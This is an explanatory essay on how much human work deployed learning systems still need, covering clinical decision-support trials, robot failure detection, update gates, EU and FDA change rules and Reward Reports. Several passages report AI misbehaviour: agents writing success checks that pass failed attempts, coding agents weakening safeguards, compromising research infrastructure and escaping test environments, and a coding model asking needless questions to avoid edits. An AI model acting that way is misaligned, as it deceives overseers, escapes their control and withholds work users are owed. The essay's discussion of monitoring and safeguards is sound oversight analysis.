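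Supervision also looks less efficient when unsafe advice is rare. In the experiment, a third of all cases involved unsafe advice. If only one in 100 did, and doctors responded as they did in the simulation, they would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe recommendations in every 10,000. They would also stop about 2,870 of the 9,900 safe ones, or about 35 for every unsafe one stopped. Supervision would then be worthwhile only if letting an unsafe dose through did at least 35 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. That is plausible for a drug that can kill, but unlikely for an app's notifications. Doctors who rarely saw unsafe advice might also become less alert to it.

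People have the most to add when they know something the system does not. In Sivaraman and colleagues' 2023 study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would want to check the patient at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The AI Clinician did not have the results of such checks. An engineer who hears a pump rattle has a similar advantage over a controller that only reads temperatures.

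In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors let through most of the wrong answers that seemed to be backed by a source. Reviewers can't be relied on to stop a plausible error unless independent evidence, such as a bedside test or another measurement, contradicts it. Laws that require human oversight do not remove this limit.

Reviewing decisions one at a time also misses faults that show up only in their combined effect. A degraded controller might choose set-points that each look sensible but together waste 3 per cent of the plant's energy. An engineer is more likely to find that fault by comparing a month of records with the old controller's results in similar weather than by approving 288 decisions a day.

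## Which decisions can be automated and which stay with people

Software could probably do much of the human work behind deployed learning systems more cheaply, including the work of an engineer who compares a month of energy records with the old controller's results. People tuned the algorithms, wrote the rewards, watched for failures and traced faults partly because no program could yet do these things well enough.

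### The case that human work will shrink

Choosing an algorithm's settings is the easiest of these jobs to automate. A program can train policies with many settings, score them and keep the best, which requires no expertise in cooling. Taylor accepts that such searches could replace human choices, but points out that the available data or simulator time limits them. If each combination needed a two-week trial on a single live cooling plant, the 32 combinations that Alibaba tried without its inventory formula would take 64 weeks, and the plant might well change in the meantime. Even the seven it tried with the formula would take 14 weeks. A simulator is faster, but if it is inaccurate, the settings that score best in it may not be the best for the plant.

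Language models can also write the reward. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that improve the way they learn. One system it covers, Eureka, uses a language model to write the code for a reward and then revise it using the results of simulated training. Ma and colleagues, who built Eureka in 2023, reported that its rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. People still supplied the measure of success for each task. Eureka helps when designers know how to measure success but not which reward will produce it. It would not have helped Meta, whose chatbot learned to say goodbye because hearts were a poor measure of success.

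ENPIRE, another system in the survey, lets coding agents change the training software after experiments on real robots. Using eight agent-robot pairs instead of one cut the time to learn a pushing task from about five hours to two, but raised the total cost.

If programs can choose the settings, write the reward and run the experiments, the routine job left for people is to watch the system and step in when it fails.

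### Fewer takeovers on a robot arm

In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the need for constant human supervision. Usually, one person watches one robot and takes over when it is about to fail. The robot arms in this study learned by imitation, copying human demonstrations instead of maximising a reward, but the supervision problem is the same.

ARMADA replaces the person watching the robot with a failure detector, which measures how far the robot's attempt so far is from the closest demonstration. If the distance exceeds a threshold set using earlier successful attempts, the robot joins a queue for help. It returns to the position it was in when the distance was last at most a fifth of its current value. A person restores the scene if necessary, takes over and finishes the job, and the recording becomes new training data.

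The team tested four tasks, including hanging a mug and folding a towel, over three rounds with retraining between them. ARMADA's share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, an earlier method that needs a person to watch full-time. ARMADA started from a higher share because moving the robot back created extra work in the first round, so it had more room to fall. Its success rate also rose more than four times as much as Sirius's.

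A lower intervention rate lets each person look after more robots. If the share of time that people control each robot falls from 40 per cent to 17 per cent, the maximum number of robots one operator could serve rises from two and a half to almost six, ignoring queues. That would be a large saving for a warehouse.

However, the detector makes mistakes. Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95 per cent over the four tasks, but in a separate comparison on the mug task it caught 78 per cent of failures and raised no alarm in 82 per cent of successes. At those rates, if 300 of 1,000 attempts failed, it would miss about 66 failures and raise about 126 false alarms. It tends to raise an alarm when a robot is only slow, and it can be late to detect subtle errors. People also still have to pick up the spilled marbles.

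When the team ran three robots at once instead of one, the operator recorded more than twice as much corrective data in the same time. The operator did less work per robot but was busy for more of the time.

### Agents that do the engineering

AI agents that do the engineers' own work pose a stronger challenge to human involvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how often agents complete tasks from the company's researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main estimates, which count only successes without human help.

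| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | – | 25% (August to October) |

Monitoring a training run resembles maintaining a deployed learner, so the 79 per cent figure is directly relevant to Taylor's last phase. An agent that fails one time in five would be a useful assistant at a cooling plant, but it should not control a clinic's temperature unsupervised. The 25 per cent figure is also relevant, because most of the faults in the two health-app trials came from the software around the learner.

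The rates for the longer tasks at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better task choices could explain part of the rise. Even so, the jobs that agents do badly now are a weak guide to what people will be doing in a few years.

People may not always have better judgement than AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement. But they also said the company's coding agent had helped produce key ideas for its latest model, and one researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

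People still steer much of the work. An earlier report in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Anthropic instead rates how far AI leads each kind of work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. None of the work the company measured was fully autonomous.

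### Where the human effort goes

Luo and colleagues argue that fewer takeovers do not show that a system needs less human oversight, because the work of controlling a robot can fall while the work of teaching and assurance rises. People teach the robot through demonstrations, corrections and labels, and assurance includes audits, calibration, upkeep of the checking software and approval of changes.

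Suppose a warehouse expands from four robots to 20 as its policy improves. These are invented figures for the hours people spend each week.

| Work | 4 robots | 20 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over from robots | 40 | 20 |
| Corrections and labels | 8 | 15 |
| Audits, upkeep of checks and approvals | 4 | 30 |
| Total | 52 | 65 |
| Total per robot | 13 | 3.25 |

A manager who looks only at takeovers per robot will see a fall of 90 per cent. Total human work per robot has fallen by 75 per cent, but the warehouse is paying for 13 more hours a week, so the table could be used to argue for or against automation. Luo and colleagues have no such measurements from a real fleet and claim only that the pattern can occur. They want researchers to report each kind of effort separately, so that readers can see where supervision shifted when takeovers fell.

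Some assurance work can be automated with a gate, a rule that decides whether an updated system may replace the current one. In one simulated study that Luo and colleagues describe, an agent kept revising the software around a robot's controller. When the robot adopted every revision, its performance got worse within a few rounds. When a gate required each revision to beat the current version first, the success rate rose from 51 to 67 per cent, and no person had to approve the individual changes.

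Somebody still has to decide how strict the gate on updates should be. In an artificial pushing task, a very cautious gate rejected every update, while a less cautious one admitted 31.6 per cent of them. In separate runs, a learner with no gate improved more than learners with either gate. Running without a gate may be fine in a simulator, where a bad update does no damage. A clinic would give up some learning to avoid one bad update, but how much to give up cannot be determined from the data.

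A gate also depends on an accurate measure of success. In another simulated study, an agent wrote a program to check whether it had succeeded. The program counted 699 later attempts as successes, but 91 per cent of them had failed, and the run ended with a success rate of 4.6 per cent. Two similar runs without that program reached 15.5 and 23.6 per cent. In a third study, an agent's changes kept passing their tests over 123 rounds, although the robot never completed the target task.

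Luo and colleagues want the system that proposes changes to be unable to alter the final measure of success. In ENPIRE, for example, the coding agents cannot edit the services that verify results. Luo and colleagues also want a separate system to control the emergency stop, the safety limits and the release of updates. Outside robotics, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

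When agents make decisions at a large scale, people can check only a tiny sample of them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public reporting on the oversight of agents, and IT之家 gives the company's own figures. Monitoring software reviewed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000 before it took effect. Other software flagged about 100,000 records a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, went to people. Human reviewers therefore relied on software to choose which records they saw.

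### Goals, risk and blame

The best argument for keeping people involved is that they can be held accountable, which doesn't depend on their being better engineers. A ride-hailing policy may raise drivers' income in two large cities and lower it in a small one. Software can estimate both effects, and a language model could propose a fairer way to weigh them than a hurried manager would. But the drivers in the small city can reasonably ask who decided that their loss was acceptable, and they cannot question, sue or vote out a policy.

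When OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its September report. An agent might have recommended the same decision about risk, but the company would still have had to accept the delay, or the blame if it had carried on. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments.

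This argument is strong, but it justifies less human work than people sometimes suppose, because a board can accept a risk once and let software apply the decision thousands of times. For example, the board might allow any new dispatch policy whose estimated gain is reliably above zero and which lowers income by no more than 1 per cent in any city. People then need to hold only a few meetings, at least until a policy causes a kind of harm that the rule doesn't cover.

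People can be accountable for a system's harm without watching it operate. A carmaker is responsible for its brakes although none of its staff sees a driver use them. Accountability is a reason to have a named person with the authority and the means to change or stop the system. Whether that person should also review individual decisions depends on how well they do it. In the sepsis experiments, doctors let about one in six unsafe recommendations go ahead.

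### A finding or a definition

Taylor calls reinforcement learning "fundamentally human in the loop" because people formulate, commission and deploy every system. This was a useful reminder to researchers who treated the decision process as given. But the description fits every system, even a controller that nobody has looked at for ten years, so no deployment could count as evidence against it. It also doesn't help a plant manager decide how many engineers to hire.

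Some of Taylor's claims can be checked against evidence. In 2023 Taylor wrote that current agents could not do any of the scientific, business or specialist analysis needed to choose a problem, and that a person had to define the reward. Language models can now at least draft such an analysis, and Eureka writes rewards. A defender of Taylor could reply that people chose the measure of success Eureka works towards or, if a model chose the measure, that people chose the model. Each reply is true, but each leaves people with less to do, until "human in the loop" means only that a person started the system.

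Whether a person is needed should be tested one job at a time, by checking what gets worse when nobody does that job. The evidence differs from job to job. ARMADA's robots improved without a person watching each one full time. In the two health-app trials, software chose what to do when the learned policy was unavailable, while developers did all the diagnosis and repair. BCOOLER, the learned cooling controller, would have had a useless safety filter if its engineers had not noticed that its networks' predictions did not depend on the actions. So some systems seem not to need full-time watching, but the health-app trials and the cooling plant did seem to need people for diagnosis. Coding agents might be able to take over that diagnosis, which could be tested by giving them the same faults.

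There is much less evidence about people who approve updates. An engineer who has approved 300 new versions in a row may have seen only good ones, or may have stopped reading the reports. To find out which, the company could slip in 20 versions with known faults, run the same 20 through its automatic gate, and compare the results. If the gate and the engineer catch the same 18, the approval adds nothing to safety, although it may still settle who is responsible. If the engineer also catches one of the two that the gate missed, the company learns of a kind of fault that the approval can catch and the gate can miss.

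### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators have to decide how much of this to make compulsory. Approval normally applies to a fixed product, but a policy that keeps learning soon becomes a different product. European and American rules deal with this similarly, by requiring the limits and the procedure for change to be approved in advance.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group is listed uses, such as hiring and safety components in water or electricity supply. The second is AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. A controller that saves energy in an office building probably falls outside both groups. A learned controller that kept drinking water safe could well be in the first, and a system sold to hospitals to advise on sepsis would probably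 be in the second.

Four of the Act's provisions matter most for systems that learn.

| Provision | What it requires | What it could mean in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, human oversight | People must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | A doctor can reject a recommended dose or switch the adviser off |
| Article 15, feedback loops | Developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs of a system that keeps learning distort its later inputs | A hiring tool must not treat its own past rankings as independent evidence of merit |
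| Article 43, changes after approval | A substantial change needs a new assessment, but changes that the provider set out in advance in the original assessment do not count as substantial | The provider can retrain within limits that it documented before launch |
| Article 72, monitoring after sale | The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | The provider looks for failures in live use, not only in its own tests |

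Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, but it does not generally require a person to approve each action. It also names automation bias as something overseers should be aware of. Awareness may not be enough, since errors in the AI's advice misled even the doctors trained in AI in the Pakistani trial.

Article 43 matters most for online learning. A provider can describe the rule by which a policy will update and the bounds on its behaviour, much as researchers register a learning algorithm before a clinical trial. A vague promise that the system will improve with use would presumably not qualify. The hard cases will be updates that stay within every documented limit but still produce unexpected behaviour.

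None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. With an approved plan, a manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

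A plan for a dosing adviser might allow retraining on records from new hospitals if the number of serious errors on a fixed set of test cases does not rise. Adding a new drug, or basing the reward on length of stay instead of survival, would almost certainly require a new application. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also state whether the changes will happen automatically and whether every copy of the device will get the same ones. Uniform changes matter for reinforcement learning because a policy that adapts separately in each hospital soon becomes many different policies, and testing one reveals little about the others.

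Under both sets of rules, software can retrain the system and run the tests. People do most of their work earlier, when they decide which changes to permit and which results should block a release. If they plan only for slow drift and the hospital changes its treatment protocol overnight, the plan will not include the right test.

### Documents that change with the system

A plan for future changes is of little use if nobody remembers why the system has its current reward. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes recording these reasons in a document called a Reward Report. People revise the report as they learn how the system behaves in use, whereas older formats, such as model cards, describe a trained model at one moment.

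The report has six parts. The first gives basic details, including who is responsible. The second explains what the system optimises, why the designers chose that goal and what might go wrong. The third describes the system's connections to the organisation and the people it affects. The fourth covers the technical design, the fifth the evaluation, and the sixth the plan for maintenance, including what would lead people to revise the system. A log records each revision of the report.

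Such a report might have helped with Composer, Cursor's coding model, which learned to ask needless questions to avoid risky edits. Before launch, the designers would have had to write down what reward a reply with no edit would get, and someone might have noticed the loophole. After the fix, the report would have recorded the new reward and the edit rate that exposed the problem, so that a later engineer would not undo the fix by accident.

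Gilbert and colleagues demonstrate the format on Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot and several other systems, but they do not test whether it prevents failures. A report also cannot cover every version of a system that updates frequently. If Cursor repeated its five-hour training cycle without a break, it would produce about 1,750 versions a year. The report would have to document the reward and the update rule, while software logged the versions. A language model could write most of the report too, but staff might then miss a bad assumption they could have noticed by explaining it themselves.

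### Firms without their own experts

Large technology companies can hire people to write these documents and act on them. Taylor saw maintenance by companies with no reinforcement learning experts as a particularly important open problem, because few people in industry had the skill. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so even those that buy a finished product will still need someone who understands it.

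Microsoft's Personalizer service handled one-step choices, such as which article to show a visitor. A customer's app sent the options and some facts about the situation, the service picked an option, and the app sent back a score for that choice. Microsoft ran the learning, but the customer still had to decide what the score measured. In September 2023 Microsoft stopped letting customers create new Personalizer resources and announced that it would retire the service on 1 October 2026.

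Project Bonsai was a product for industrial control. It let engineers who knew a machine but not machine learning break a task into lessons and train a controller in a simulator. Microsoft bought the start-up behind it in 2018 and wound the product down in 2023. The two closures show that a supplier's decision can end a learning system that works well. Customers cannot automate this risk away, and they then need a replacement or an old controller to go back to. The closures do not prove that the technology failed, since companies drop products for many reasons.

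Cost is another obstacle for small firms. Luo and colleagues give a simple condition for when reusable tools such as failure detectors and reset routines pay for themselves:

Σᵢ (sᵢ − mᵢ) > C₀

Here C₀ is what it takes to set up the tool, sᵢ is what the tool saves on its i-th use and mᵢ is the upkeep for that use, all in the same unit. The total net saving has to exceed C₀ before a change in the task or the equipment makes the tool obsolete. Suppose a failure detector for a cooling plant takes 300 hours to build, saves 12 hours a month and needs 4 hours of upkeep a month. The owner recovers the 300 hours after 37.5 months, but not if the chillers are replaced after three years. A supplier with 50 plants similar enough to share the detector would recover the 300 hours in less than a month.

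This favours suppliers that look after many similar sites, and it suggests that automation will reach a chain of supermarkets before a single hospital. General-purpose coding agents could make the 300 hours much cheaper, but they would not give the hospital a way to tell good work from bad. If an agent completes about half of its longer tasks, an experienced engineer can keep the good half and redo the rest, but a firm with no such engineer may install the failed work too. Leaving the final decision to a person works only if that person can judge the work. In an example from Anthropic relayed by The Rundown AI, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

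A firm without in-house experts can still keep some control. Its contract can require access to the logs, notice of every change to the reward, and enough warning before a service closes. The firm can also keep the old controller in working order and have an outside specialist review the system once or twice a year and after any new equipment is installed. Its staff can specify which rooms must never overheat without understanding the neural network, and they are probably the only people who know.
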